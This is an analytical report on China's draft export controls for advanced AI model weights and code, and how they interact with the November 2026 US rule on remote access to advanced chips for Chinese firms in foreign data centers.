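**Foreign hyperscalers.** A developer could argue that encryption and protected memory make the risk just as controllable on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. The argument has technical merit, but Chinese officials are unlikely to be comfortable with it because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities order American providers to hand over data they control, even if the servers are in another country.

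### The same model in two neighboring buildings

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou has finished a closed model with 2.5 trillion parameters and wants to serve customers in Southeast Asia by putting a copy in each of two neighboring data centers in Johor, Malaysia. The developer's Malaysian subsidiary built and runs one of them, and leases chips in the other, which is Malaysian-owned. The table is based on the assumptions that the leased site needs an ordinary license, that the company takes two weeks to prepare a contract with its subsidiary, and that officials use all the time the law allows.

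| Step | Company-owned facility | Leased compute next door |
|---|---|---|
| First filing | Application for an automatic license | Application in Zhejiang for a letter of intent |
| First review | Almost none, according to the ministry | Up to 30 working days |
| Contract with the subsidiary | Possibly needed | 10 working days |
| Second review | None expected | Up to 15 working days |
| Copying the weights at 10 gigabits per second | A little over an hour | A little over an hour |
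| Total wait | Perhaps a few days, with no official limit | Up to 55 working days, or 11 weeks |

The registrations of DeepSeek and MiniMax in October 2026 took no more than a week. This is the best available hint of how quickly the ministry's online platform can work, although registering is simpler than licensing.

Eleven weeks is a long time for a model that its developer may replace within a few months. The developer's foreign customers might get the new model from the company-owned facility in March but not from the leased one until late May. A model restricted only because of its ranking might drop out of the top 10 during the review.

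Owning a data center abroad counts as an outbound investment, for which a Chinese company normally has to file with the authorities or get their approval. In industries that involve restricted technology, the investor must also submit proof that the authorities have approved the export, according to the law firm Zhong Lun (中伦, 2026). A developer planning a new site might therefore need approval to export the model before the data center exists. Building the center then takes most of a year, so ownership saves time only for firms that already have a facility or expect to move many models into it.

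As a shortcut, the developer in the example could get the automatic license, copy the model to its own facility and then send it next door over a short cable. The second copy never crosses the Chinese border, so on a literal reading of the ministry's transfer test it is not an export.

The outbound investment rules probably close this route because, as 中伦 explains, they forbid investors to export *or use* restricted technology abroad without permission. If the automatic license allowed the model only in the company's own facility, running it next door would be unapproved use, and the company could also face the lower range of fines for exceeding its license. This depends on the license specifying a location, and the ministry has not said what conditions it would set.

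### Whether each update needs a new license

Developers often change their models. They may fix a fault in the software around a model, train the model further on new examples, or add an adapter, which is a small file of extra weights that changes the model's behavior. The draft does not specify which of these changes would require a new license.

According to JETRO, an ordinary license under the current rules covers one technology export contract, and the exporter must go through licensing again if the contract's main terms change. Fixing a bug in the customer's web page clearly doesn't change a main term, but replacing a model named in the contract with a successor that has twice as many parameters clearly does. It is less clear whether further training does, because the model keeps its name and size but every weight may be different. The new weights file also wouldn't be on the list of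 technical materials that the exporter submitted, which makes the question harder to settle.

A strict reading would be very burdensome for leased sites. A developer that improved its model every two weeks would have four or five applications pending at any time if each version needed the full 45 working days of review. It would have one or two if the original letter of intent covered later versions and only the 15-day review applied.

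A developer could try to solve the problem in the contract by licensing its subsidiary a family of models rather than a particular file, with all updates for two years, up to a stated size and for stated uses. In 第一财经, Liu of Zhong Lun recommends that overseas AI contracts set out the scope of the technology, where and for what the recipient may use it, and who may develop it further, though Liu's reason is that vague terms can cause intellectual property disputes. Officials might refuse to approve models that don't exist yet, but they would at least know the license's limits.

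General dual-use licenses already allow several exports to be approved together and can last up to three years. MiniMax's interim registration also covered models the company had yet to release. The ministry could let licenses cover unreleased models too, although it has less reason to insist on details in a registration, which doesn't approve anything.

Lawyers have not given a clear public answer on whether updated weights need a new filing. Yuyuan Tantian reports that companies want to know whether clearer operating guidance will follow. Updates are an obvious subject for that guidance. Until it arrives, the safest assumption is that new weights need a new filing if the model still meets one of the draft's limits. That would be a nuisance in a company-owned facility, but on leased compute it could leave foreign customers permanently several versions behind.

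### Could officials slow down or withdraw an automatic license?

A company that builds a data center abroad to get automatic licenses is making a multi-year investment based on a promise in a press statement. The ministry has set itself no deadline. It said, in a description published by Xinhua, that approval on filing would be "basically" achieved. Officials can always request more documents. The ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, but the two ministries can use the same power to add entries or narrow the cases that qualify.

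China's rare earth licenses show how much damage delays can do. In April 2025, the government began requiring dual-use licenses to export seven rare earth metals and magnets containing them. Exports remained legal, but approvals came so slowly that Ford and Suzuki had to stop some car production within about two months. These were ordinary licenses, with a normal review limit of 45 working days. China introduced the requirement during a trade dispute with the United States, and AI models could easily become part of another such dispute.

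The ministry replies that naming the cases in advance makes approval more transparent and predictable. Chinese commentary mostly agrees. Yuyuan Tantian points out that the ministry explained in more detail what it would leave alone than what it would control. Ren Qing, a partner at Global Law Office in Beijing, says in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) that the additions are limited to core and advanced technologies and would not unduly disrupt cooperation with other countries. The start-up founder interviewed by 财联社 says that smaller firms previously had to judge for themselves what was allowed, and often limited their activity abroad to be safe.

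The reply is convincing for a company that plainly qualifies, because the company can point to a published category, and an official who refused would have to explain why. The reply is much weaker for a joint venture or a developer that uses another Chinese company's cloud, because it is unclear whether either fits the category. Even a company that clearly qualifies cannot tell from the category how long it will wait for a decision.

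General Chinese law gives license holders some protection. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, an authority that refuses a license must give reasons and tell the applicant how to appeal. It may withdraw a valid license in the public interest if the rules or circumstances change significantly, but it must compensate the holder for the resulting property losses. The ministry has not said whether a developer that lost its automatic license would have to delete a model already running abroad or only stop sending new versions.

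## Separate model versions, state approval and control from China

The draft could lead Chinese AI firms to build weaker versions of their models for foreign data centers. It could also require them to get government approval before deploying a model there, and put them under pressure to keep control of their technology in China. Reuters and several analysts have predicted the approvals and the pressure. The weaker versions are an inference from the draft's technical limits, and no company is known to have announced one.

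### Weaker models for foreign servers

A firm with a restricted closed model could keep it in China and put a less capable one on servers in Johor. If the second model is below all the draft's limits, the firm needs no license for it, even if someone else owns the servers.

The simplest choice is a smaller model from the same family. Developers often train several sizes on much the same data, so a firm whose best model has 2.5 trillion parameters may already have one with 600 billion. An older model may also work, because models fall in the rankings as competitors release better ones. But age helps only with the ranking test, so an old model with 2.5 trillion parameters is still above the size limit.

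A firm can also use distillation to make a smaller model and send only that model's weights out of China. It runs the large model in China on many prompts, collects the answers, and trains the small model to reproduce them. The small model can also learn from the probabilities that the large one assigned to each possible next word, which contain more information than the answers alone.

Distillation needs little computing compared with training a large model from scratch. For example, a small model with 30 billion active parameters might learn from 1 trillion tokens, all written by a large model with 80 billion active parameters. Training the small model would take 6 × (30 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^23 operations. Writing the tokens would take about two operations per active parameter for each token, or 1.6 × 10^23. The total is about 0.3% of the draft's limit of 10^26 operations. A thousand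 H100s could do the training in five or six days. Writing the text would take them longer, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

The size limit applies to the number of parameters, so storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file to a quarter but doesn't bring a model below the limit. Engineers can reduce the number of parameters by deleting some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model and training the rest a little more. Removing a quarter of the weights from a 2.5-trillion-parameter model would leave about 1.9 trillion, just under the limit.

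Making a model smaller also doesn't avoid the restriction on models trained on important data, which applies at any size. Distillation might avoid it, because the small model may be trained only on the large model's answers and not on the protected records. The ministry has not said how it would treat such a model.

### What a weaker version costs

Small models handle routine questions fairly well but tend to fall behind on long tasks, where errors accumulate. If a large model gets each step right 98% of the time and a small one 95%, the large model completes a 20-step task about 67% of the time and the small one about 36%. The difference would hurt most in the market for software agents, where serving customers from a nearby data center is especially useful.

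A weaker closed model would also have to compete with stronger models that are free to download. A bank in Jakarta can already install Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on its own servers. The bank has little reason to pay another Chinese firm for a closed model that the firm shrank to avoid needing a license.

The developer would also have to test two models for safety, fix faults in both, and adjust its software for each, since instructions that work well with one model often work less well with another. It could limit the loss of quality by answering easy requests in Johor and sending hard ones to the large model in China, because the draft does not restrict API access to models hosted in China. That would not help with customers who refuse to send their data to China.

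A smaller overseas version could still need a license under the ranking test if it performs very well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is below the size limit, but South Reviews places it in the global top 10. If DeepSeek had kept the weights private, it would need a license to install the model abroad. A firm can be confident of avoiding a license only if its overseas version is clearly behind the leading models. Keeping a model off public rankings is difficult because outsiders can test any model they can reach through an API.

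A separate version also helps only with serving customers. If the firm wants to train its 2.5-trillion-parameter model in Johor, it has to send restricted source code there, whatever it later sells to foreign customers. To avoid that export, it would need enough advanced chips to train the model in China, and firms went abroad mainly because those chips are scarce in China.

In the closest precedent, Nvidia designed its A800 and H800 chips to stay within US government limits, but the government later barred them. A Chinese developer that trimmed a model to 1.9 trillion parameters would run a similar risk, because the ministries can revise the catalogue.

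Many firms would find it easier to publish the full model. Once the weights are public, the firm can run them on any foreign server without a license. But competitors can run them too, which is presumably why Baidu has kept ERNIE 5.0 closed.

### Which deployments need approval

Firms would need approval to transfer the underlying technology abroad or deploy it there only if the technology is restricted, and only once the revised catalogue takes effect. Until then, firms have to register, and officials have no stated power to refuse. Some reports overstate this by describing a general approval requirement. *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* (2026), an article by the Russian outlet CNews that draws on Reuters, says that transferring the technology or deploying it outside China will now require permission from the Chinese authorities.

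Even after that, officials would have a real decision to make mainly when a firm wants to put a restricted closed model on a foreign customer's servers, and probably also when it wants to use leased chips. Models that are below the limits or already public would need no license, and a company-owned overseas facility should get one automatically.

The approval requirement may affect open releases most. Before the draft, a Chinese developer could upload its weights whenever it chose. Under the draft, it would first need an automatic license if the unpublished model exceeded one of the limits. Officials would therefore learn of every such release in advance, and this would be their only chance to stop it, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Officials could plausibly use that chance, given that the summer talks covered limiting access to open models as well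 as closed ones.

Yuyuan Tantian argues that testing a model for dangerous abilities takes far less computing than training it, so government departments and research institutes can do it themselves. If so, officials could examine a model before release rather than rely on its size. But a serious test takes time, and the ministry has promised to issue automatic licenses almost as soon as firms file. To use the license as a safety check, the ministry would have to give up that promise or test models before firms file.

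### What delay could achieve

Licensing delays would affect firms very differently. A company that serves foreign customers from China could continue, because API access needs no license. A company with an approved model in Johor could presumably keep running it while officials considered the next one. Its customers would still have a service but would have to use an older model, which is inconvenient when developers release new models every few months.

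Delay would do more harm to a firm entering a new market. A developer bidding to install a closed model for a Malaysian hospital can't deliver anything until it has its license, and the hospital may choose an American supplier in the meantime. Officials could make the developer lose the contract by asking for more documents, without refusing the application. Delay could also hurt an open release, because a model that would have led the rankings in March may attract little attention in June.

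There is no evidence so far that officials are using delay in this way. DeepSeek and MiniMax, the main companies known to have dealt with the interim system, completed registration within a week, although Stan notes that The Next Web had not independently verified the Yuyuan Tantian post announcing this. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* mentions concerns that the rules could make it harder for firms to take their models abroad just as foreign developers are turning to them because they are cheaper. Those concerns are about licensing, which has not begun.

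Companies have said little publicly about the draft beyond the labs' questions about foreign-owned servers and requests for clearer guidance. No firm is known to have moved a model out of a leased data center because of the draft. Some Chinese flagship models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5, have been late, but The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delays to American restrictions.

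### Chinese owners or Chinese soil

By keeping control in China, the Chinese government may mean that Chinese companies should own the technology and decide who uses it, or that the servers themselves should be in China. Government consultations in the summer of 2026 already mixed these two aims. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the Ministry of Commerce was asking AI and chip companies how to keep strategic technologies from moving overseas or falling under Western ownership.

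The October draft is stricter about foreign control of a model than about running it abroad. A Chinese firm could put a restricted model in its own Malaysian data center with an automatic license. It would need an ordinary license to install the same model for a Malaysian bank, even in the same town, because the bank would then hold the weights. The easier terms for data centers that Chinese companies run abroad suggest that keeping servers in China is not the government's main aim.

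Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura expects Beijing to favor keeping research and intellectual property in China while firms earn money abroad. He is right about control but only partly right about location. The draft gives firms a reason to keep unpublished code and weights in China, where they need no export license. But it also gives a firm that wants to compute abroad a reason to own the facility and put its own employees in charge.

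That would depart from current practice. Chinese companies typically lease overseas data centers that non-Chinese companies own and run, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report. A data center operator in Singapore told the newspaper that coming there was "an obvious choice" because developers need the best chips and the arrangement is legal.

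A Chinese firm that builds a data center in Johor to satisfy Beijing may still be unable to equip it with Nvidia's best hardware, which American rules long let Chinese companies rent but not buy. It could use Chinese chips instead, but those are in short supply in China and harder to use for large training runs. They may be good enough for serving finished models, so firms probably have a stronger incentive to own data centers for serving than for training.

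### Beijing's support for building abroad

On 7 September 2026, less than six weeks before the draft, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a plan for the information and communications industry up to 2030. It encourages companies to build and run infrastructure in emerging markets, including 5G networks, computing facilities, AI and satellite communications, as CCTV's *十万卡集群将越来越多！事关国产算力，重磅部署* (2026) reports. The plan also calls for exchanges between Chinese computing companies and foreign partners that lead to projects.

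The industry ministry's plan is good evidence that Beijing does not want to bring all Chinese computing home. Its phrase "build and run" also closely matches the Ministry of Commerce's easier terms for centers that companies build and run themselves. But the plan is about infrastructure, and it does not promise that firms may take their best model weights abroad. A Chinese company can build a data center in Indonesia for local customers without putting a leading Chinese model in it.

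The two policies could also conflict. The industry ministry encourages work such as designing a center with 12,000 accelerator cards for an Indonesian telecom operator, but a Chinese company would need a license to do it because the draft restricts technology for clusters of more than 10,000 cards. If the company kept the center and ran it itself, it should qualify for an automatic license.

Most of the computing in the plan would be in China. The target is 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing by 2030 (one EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second). If the ministry counts at 16-bit precision, as is usual for such figures, that equals the peak speed of about 9.8 million H100s. Chinese firms could have access to about one million H100-equivalents abroad in 2026, according to estimates from before the new US rule. Beijing evidently sees foreign centers as an addition to a much larger network at home. The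 plan also calls for greater efforts to adapt computing facilities to Chinese chips, which would in time reduce the need to rent Nvidia chips abroad.

### Manus's move to Singapore

A company could try to avoid Chinese controls by ceasing to be a Chinese company. The best-documented attempt is by Manus, an AI agent start-up. According to South Reviews, Manus became famous in the spring of 2025 and moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore that summer. In December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion and use its agent technology in products such as the Meta AI assistant.

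Several Chinese ministries began an investigation less than two weeks after the deal became public. In April 2026, the state planning agency's office for reviewing the security risks of foreign investments prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement and was operating independently again. The Fudan Development Institute, a think tank at Fudan University in Shanghai, had criticized Manus's approach as "bath-style" expansion abroad, apparently meaning that it tried to wash off its Chinese origin.

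The authorities did all this before the October draft existed, so they did not need the catalogue to stop a foreign takeover. AI-RADAR's *China's New Outbound Investment Rules Complicate AI Acquisitions* describes the planning agency's approach as "technology-tracing", in which officials examine where a technology came from and how the buyer would use it. Relocating to Singapore therefore gives a company little protection from this kind of review.

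The draft would give the authorities an earlier chance to intervene. If another agent company followed the same route after the revised catalogue took effect, and its unpublished planning software met one of the draft's limits, it would need a license to copy the software from Beijing to Singapore. A later sale to an American buyer might not move any more technology out of China, but it could still be subject to foreign investment review. The outbound investment rules, in force since July 2026, would also apply to the company's move. South Reviews describes those rules as controlling what companies do with their people and shares, while the catalogue identifies the technologies the state regards as core national assets.

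The remedy in the Manus case suggests that the Chinese authorities cared more about who owned the company than where it was based. They made Meta give up the company, and there is no public sign that they ordered Manus to return to China. But this is a single case involving an American buyer during a period of intense rivalry, so it is weak evidence of how they would treat a company that moved to Singapore and remained under its Chinese founders' control.

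Companies can reduce the risk by raising money in China. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October 2026, according to Stan. South Reviews reports that Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027. Neither move is known to be a response to the draft, but a developer that takes money from Chinese investors avoids the questions that a foreign controlling owner would raise.

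### A light system that could become stricter

Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, defended the draft in response to talk among investors and foreign policy researchers that China was cutting off AI exports. It argues that the catalogue controls particular acts of exporting rather than the technology itself. It also says that officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026 and had research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies assess it. A favorable description is expected from a state-linked account, but Reuters took a similar view in a report carried by AsiaOne. It said the distinction between access and deployment could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while giving Beijing more oversight of sensitive transfers.

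Others see the start of stricter controls. In *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, Hsiao (2026) argued after the July talks that China and the United States increasingly regard leading models as strategic assets to control rather than export freely. Hsiao thought Beijing was moving toward limits on overseas access. The draft does not impose such limits, although it does treat the weights and code of leading models as assets to guard. South Reviews, which is broadly favorable to the draft, says the control list also gives China bargaining chips in international AI negotiations. The list can serve that purpose only if the government can tighten or loosen it.

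The ministries could quite easily lower the size limit or drop API access from the list of exempt activities. The main text of Announcement No. 48 contains only one AI exemption, for technology that is already public. The exemption for API access and the automatic license for a company's own cloud come from the Ministry of Commerce's accompanying answers, which 第一财经 carried.

Tightening the rules would also have a downside for China. Reuters reports that American chip controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, and Chinese firms have tried to catch up partly by using foreign data centers. Making it hard to send training code to those centers would hinder these firms further. Tightening the rules on foreign customers and buyers would do China less harm, because Chinese developers could still train on foreign chips and sell access to their models.

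## How the US rule on remote access to chips limits the same choices

On 19 November 2026, about a month after the Chinese draft came out, the US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), closed most of the loophole that had let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy. Its rule requires suppliers to get a US license before shipping advanced chips to any foreign data center that will give Chinese-headquartered companies more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Developers use far more computing power than that to train a leading model.

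The US rule is an interim final rule, which means it took effect at once but BIS may still change it. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. In its press release, BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule.

### Whom the rule binds

The rule puts the licensing duty on the companies that supply and host the chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, covers exports, shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A company needs a license for any of these if it knows the chips will go to a data center that gives a Chinese-headquartered company "direct or indirect" access to a significant volume of computing. The word "indirect" matters for deals such as Tencent's, which ran through a Japanese cloud provider.

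Before the new rule, renting chips remotely was outside the controls. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule mostly keeps that position but controls the delivery of the chips that providers rent out.

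A company counts as Chinese if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. (The rule also covers other countries under a US arms embargo.) Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary therefore counts as Chinese. The Malaysian company with three local directors that a Chinese developer set up to rent servers in Kuala Lumpur probably did too, because an offshore holding company that exists only on paper does not move the headquarters out of China.

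Manus, an agent start-up, would be a harder case. Its headquarters are in Singapore, so on a literal reading of the rule, a data center operator needs no license to serve it. But BIS also expects data centers and chip sellers to check for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in China, and a cautious operator might turn Manus away because of its founders. Moving to Singapore could help a company under the US rule but get it into trouble with the Chinese authorities.

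The license requirement can also arise after the chips are delivered. If a data center in Johor bought its chips for Malaysian customers and later rents a large block of them to ByteDance, the owner or operator needs a license for the change. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the requirement applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale.

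A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS chose these countries because it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted from them. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the supplier files certain reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Johor more easily than a Malaysian competitor can, but its supplier would still need a license if the chips were for a large Chinese tenant.

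The rule appears not to cover data centers inside the United States, since a sale from one American company to another is not an export. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The US government would be unlikely to keep allowing this if many of them did so.

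### How much computing 12 million TPP is

The limit is 12 million TPP (total processing performance). The measure is simple to calculate:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. Dividing 12 million by 15,800 gives about 760 chips. Huxiu calculates 750 and compares them to four or five server cabinets. That comparison fits Nvidia's newest cabinets, which hold 72 Blackwell chips each, but H100s would take up many more cabinets.

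The next table compares the limit with clusters that Chinese firms have used or tried to rent. It assumes a TPP of about 36,000 for a B200 and, where the chip type is unknown, the TPP of an H100.

| Cluster | Chips | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's cluster for V3, in China | 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 2.7 |
| Unnamed developer in Malaysia, March 2025 | About 2,400 of unknown type | 38 million | 3 |
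| ByteDance subsidiary in Norway | 2,304 B200s | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent through a Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |
| Tencent's planned lease from Oracle in Southeast Asia | About 100,000 of unknown type | 1.6 billion | 130 |

Every foreign lease in the table is well above the limit, including the one in Norway, because the rule applies worldwide.

A cluster just below the US limit is still useful. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s could perform the 3.3 × 10^24 operations needed to train DeepSeek's V3 in about four months. Training the hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take almost a year, which is too slow for a developer whose competitors release new models every few months. Reaching 10^26 operations, the compute limit in the Chinese draft, would take more than ten years.

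TPP measures how fast the chips can work, not how long a customer uses them. A developer that rents 1,500 H100s for one week is over the limit, while one that rents 700 for three years is under it, despite getting almost 75 times as much computing. The rule therefore restricts large training runs most, since they need many chips at the same time, and does much less to stop slow, steady work on smaller models.

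It is unclear whether the limit of 12 million TPP applies to each company, as some reports say, or to all the Chinese companies using a data center combined. BIS's text refers to computing for "an entity", which supports the first reading, but Morrison Foerster describes a total for Chinese "companies" at one data center or across several linked ones. Suppose three Chinese start-ups each rent 300 H100s in the same building in Johor. Each uses 4.7 million TPP, for a total of 14.2 million. If the limit applies to the building, the landlord needs a license for its next chips even though no single tenant is near the limit. Until BIS clarifies this, a landlord would be wise to add up the computing power rented by all its Chinese tenants.

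Lawyers at Morrison Foerster define linked data centers as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as a single whole. A company that rented 600 H100s at each of four sites would stay below the limit only if the sites ran independently, so it could not use them together for one training run.

### Serving models under the rule

The limit covers running models as well as training them. BIS emphasizes training in its summary, but its explanation of the rule refers to computing power for "training or running" advanced models. The only type of use the rule exempts is commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users or products for online shoppers.

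The exemption is valuable to ByteDance because its apps depend on recommendations, but it doesn't cover the company's chatbots. ByteDance would presumably need to show the data center operators it rents from which chips it uses for which work, which is difficult if engineers move jobs around a shared cluster during the day.

Serving a model is still easier to fit under the limit. A closed model with 2.5 trillion parameters takes up 2.5 terabytes at 8 bits per weight. Forty H100s have 3.2 terabytes of memory, enough for the model and some room for users' requests, so 760 H100s could run 19 copies. That would be enough for a few corporate customers, but hardly for a popular app. A firm could add sites in other countries, but BIS might treat them as linked if they shared incoming requests.

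SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to train at home and serve customers from abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). One way to do that is to let foreign companies run the models. Huxiu reports that Moonshot has been discussing revenue sharing with several American cloud companies that would host Kimi K3 on their own chips. The Chinese draft would not prevent this, because K3's weights are already public. The American rule's effect would depend on whom the cloud company provides the computing for. If it sells K3 to its own customers and pays Moonshot a fee, the customers seem to be the ones using the chips. But BIS's wording covers computing provided "to or for" a Chinese company, and the more the arrangement looks like Moonshot's own service on rented machines, the weaker the case that the computing is only for the customers.

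### What happens by 17 February 2027

Data centers that were already providing Chinese companies with more than the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license to continue. BIS will review applications case by case rather than refuse them automatically, but 90 days is short for an operator that has never applied before.

BIS says a landlord that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This threatens its future chip purchases, since its current chips are already installed. For a landlord that plans to keep expanding with Nvidia hardware, losing future supplies would be worse than losing a tenant. A landlord that depends on one Chinese customer might see it differently. ByteDance's Norwegian order provided about three quarters of its European landlord's revenue that year, according to Huxiu.

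Past leases may also cause trouble for landlords. Morrison Foerster says BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Landlords had BIS's own 2009 and 2014 opinions to rely on, but now they must decide how much to disclose about old contracts when they apply.

Suppliers have even less time. Under certain conditions, chips already in transit on 19 November can still be delivered until 21 December 2026.

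### Company-owned facilities and facilities in China

The US restricted chips for Chinese-owned data centers abroad before it introduced the rule on renting. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a license to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Framework, which had rewritten parts of the same regulations, and this made it unclear whether the license requirement still applied. BIS (2026) confirmed that it did in guidance of 31 May 2026. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), a legal analysis, explains that the requirement also covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

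Many chips may have reached those subsidiaries in the meantime. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* cites an industry source who told Reuters that "Chinese-linked entities" could have received hundreds of thousands. This is one person's estimate, and the phrase may include more than company-owned facilities. The May guidance did not order data centers to switch off chips they already had, so a Chinese firm that equipped its own center in Malaysia during that year may be in a better position than one that must buy chips now.

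Washington has somewhat loosened its limits on chips for data centers in China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licenses covering Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has more memory. The change did not cover the faster Blackwell chips. A Chinese buyer has to vet its own customers so that no banned company can use the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips* (2026).

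### Beijing's and Washington's demands compared

The table shows what each government would require for a closed model that exceeds one of the Chinese draft's limits. The Chinese column applies once the revised catalogue takes effect.

| Where the chips are | Beijing's draft | Washington's rules |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese company's own facility abroad | Automatic license for unpublished code and weights | License to supply advanced chips, in any quantity |
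| Leased compute abroad, above 12 million TPP | Probably an ordinary license for code and weights | License to supply chips to the data center; existing services need one by 17 February 2027 |
| Leased compute abroad, below 12 million TPP | Probably an ordinary license for code and weights | No license for remote access, but new chips for the five named countries need one unless an American company is the buyer |
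| A facility in China | No export license; foreign customers may use the model over the network | License to supply chips; case-by-case review up to the H200 |

Beijing's draft rules would make ownership easier only in comparison with leasing. Before the draft, a firm generally needed no license to copy a large model to either kind of facility, so even an automatic license would add a step. Washington had already restricted sales to Chinese-owned facilities for three years when it brought large leases under similar control in November 2026.

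The two governments' preferences conflict most for small sites. Suppose the Hangzhou developer wants to serve its 2.5-trillion-parameter model from 600 H100s in Johor. If it leases chips that a Malaysian company has already installed, it uses about 9.5 million TPP, and the landlord needs no American license as long as its other Chinese tenants don't push the total over the limit. But the developer may have to wait up to 11 weeks for its Chinese license. If it builds its own site, the Chinese license should arrive within days, but Nvidia's distributor can't deliver any H100s without the US government's permission.

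Chinese chips would avoid the need for an Nvidia shipment, but BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export rules. A company in China can largely ignore that warning, but its Malaysian subsidiary faces a greater risk because it may need American software, banks and suppliers.

The two sets of rules conflict little over large training runs, since both favor training in China. A developer that trains at home sends no code abroad and needs no American approval for a lease, but it still has to find enough chips.

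### Canceled leases and frozen loans

Some large deals collapsed before the rule came out. On 3 November, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's sales staff were telling cloud partners to reserve at least 51% of capacity in new contracts for customers from outside China. A day later, Oracle dropped its planned lease to Tencent, worth about $7 billion over five years, because American officials objected. Both accounts come from Huxiu's chronology.

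Moonshot has reportedly canceled a lease worth about $150 million for Nvidia's B300 chips in an Indonesian data center. Moonshot had planned to start using the chips in 2027 at the earliest, reportedly to train K4, the successor to Kimi K3. Huxiu links the cancellation to the US rule but does not name the outlet that reported it or give a date. The link is plausible because a cluster for training a model larger than K3 would almost certainly exceed 12 million TPP.

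The Chinese draft could also have affected that project. K4 is supposed to be much larger than K3, which is already above the draft's size limit. K4's training code would therefore be restricted technology, and Moonshot would probably have needed an ordinary license to send it to a leased site. There is no evidence that the draft influenced the company. The Chinese license requirement is not yet in force, while the American rule already applied to any new chips for the Indonesian landlord.

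Suppliers and banks have also become cautious. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries named in the rule. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia hardware, and banks are said to have frozen loans for such projects. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or canceled since the rule. Delayed deals may still go ahead if BIS grants licenses, so this total may overstate permanent losses.

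The rule is only one part of the American policy behind these effects. On 23 November, the Commerce Department put the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms on its Entity List, so suppliers generally need a license to send them American technology. Megaspeed had been under investigation for supplying Chinese customers with American computing power, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. A bank that froze a loan in late November may have been reacting to the listings as much as to the 12-million limit.

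The known effects of the Chinese draft are much smaller. DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered, and lawyers and labs have asked how the rules would work.

### The return to Chinese chips and inland data centers

Huxiu describes a great migration of Chinese AI back to domestic chips and inland data centers. Its article appeared one day after the rule took effect, so most of its examples must predate the rule. DeepSeek, its main example, never moved its core training abroad.

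DeepSeek's experience shows that Chinese chips have improved. According to Huxiu, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was post-trained on a cluster of about 1,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips. Post-training is the stage in which a finished base model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. It usually takes less computing than the original training, so this does not show that Huawei's chips could replace an Nvidia cluster for all of a model's training. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said that a shortage of advanced computing limited how many requests V4-Pro could handle, and that prices would fall once Huawei's newer Ascend 950 systems were available in quantity.

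The inland data centers are part of a national program to move computing to regions with cheap power. Qingyang, Gui'an, Horinger and Ulanqab already have Ascend clusters. The planned capacity in Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, is 800 megawatts, almost as much as all of Johor had at the end of 2025. Its builders expected to deliver the first 120 megawatts within a year. But unless Huawei and its competitors can make enough good chips, Ulanqab could end up with empty machine rooms, as earlier projects did.

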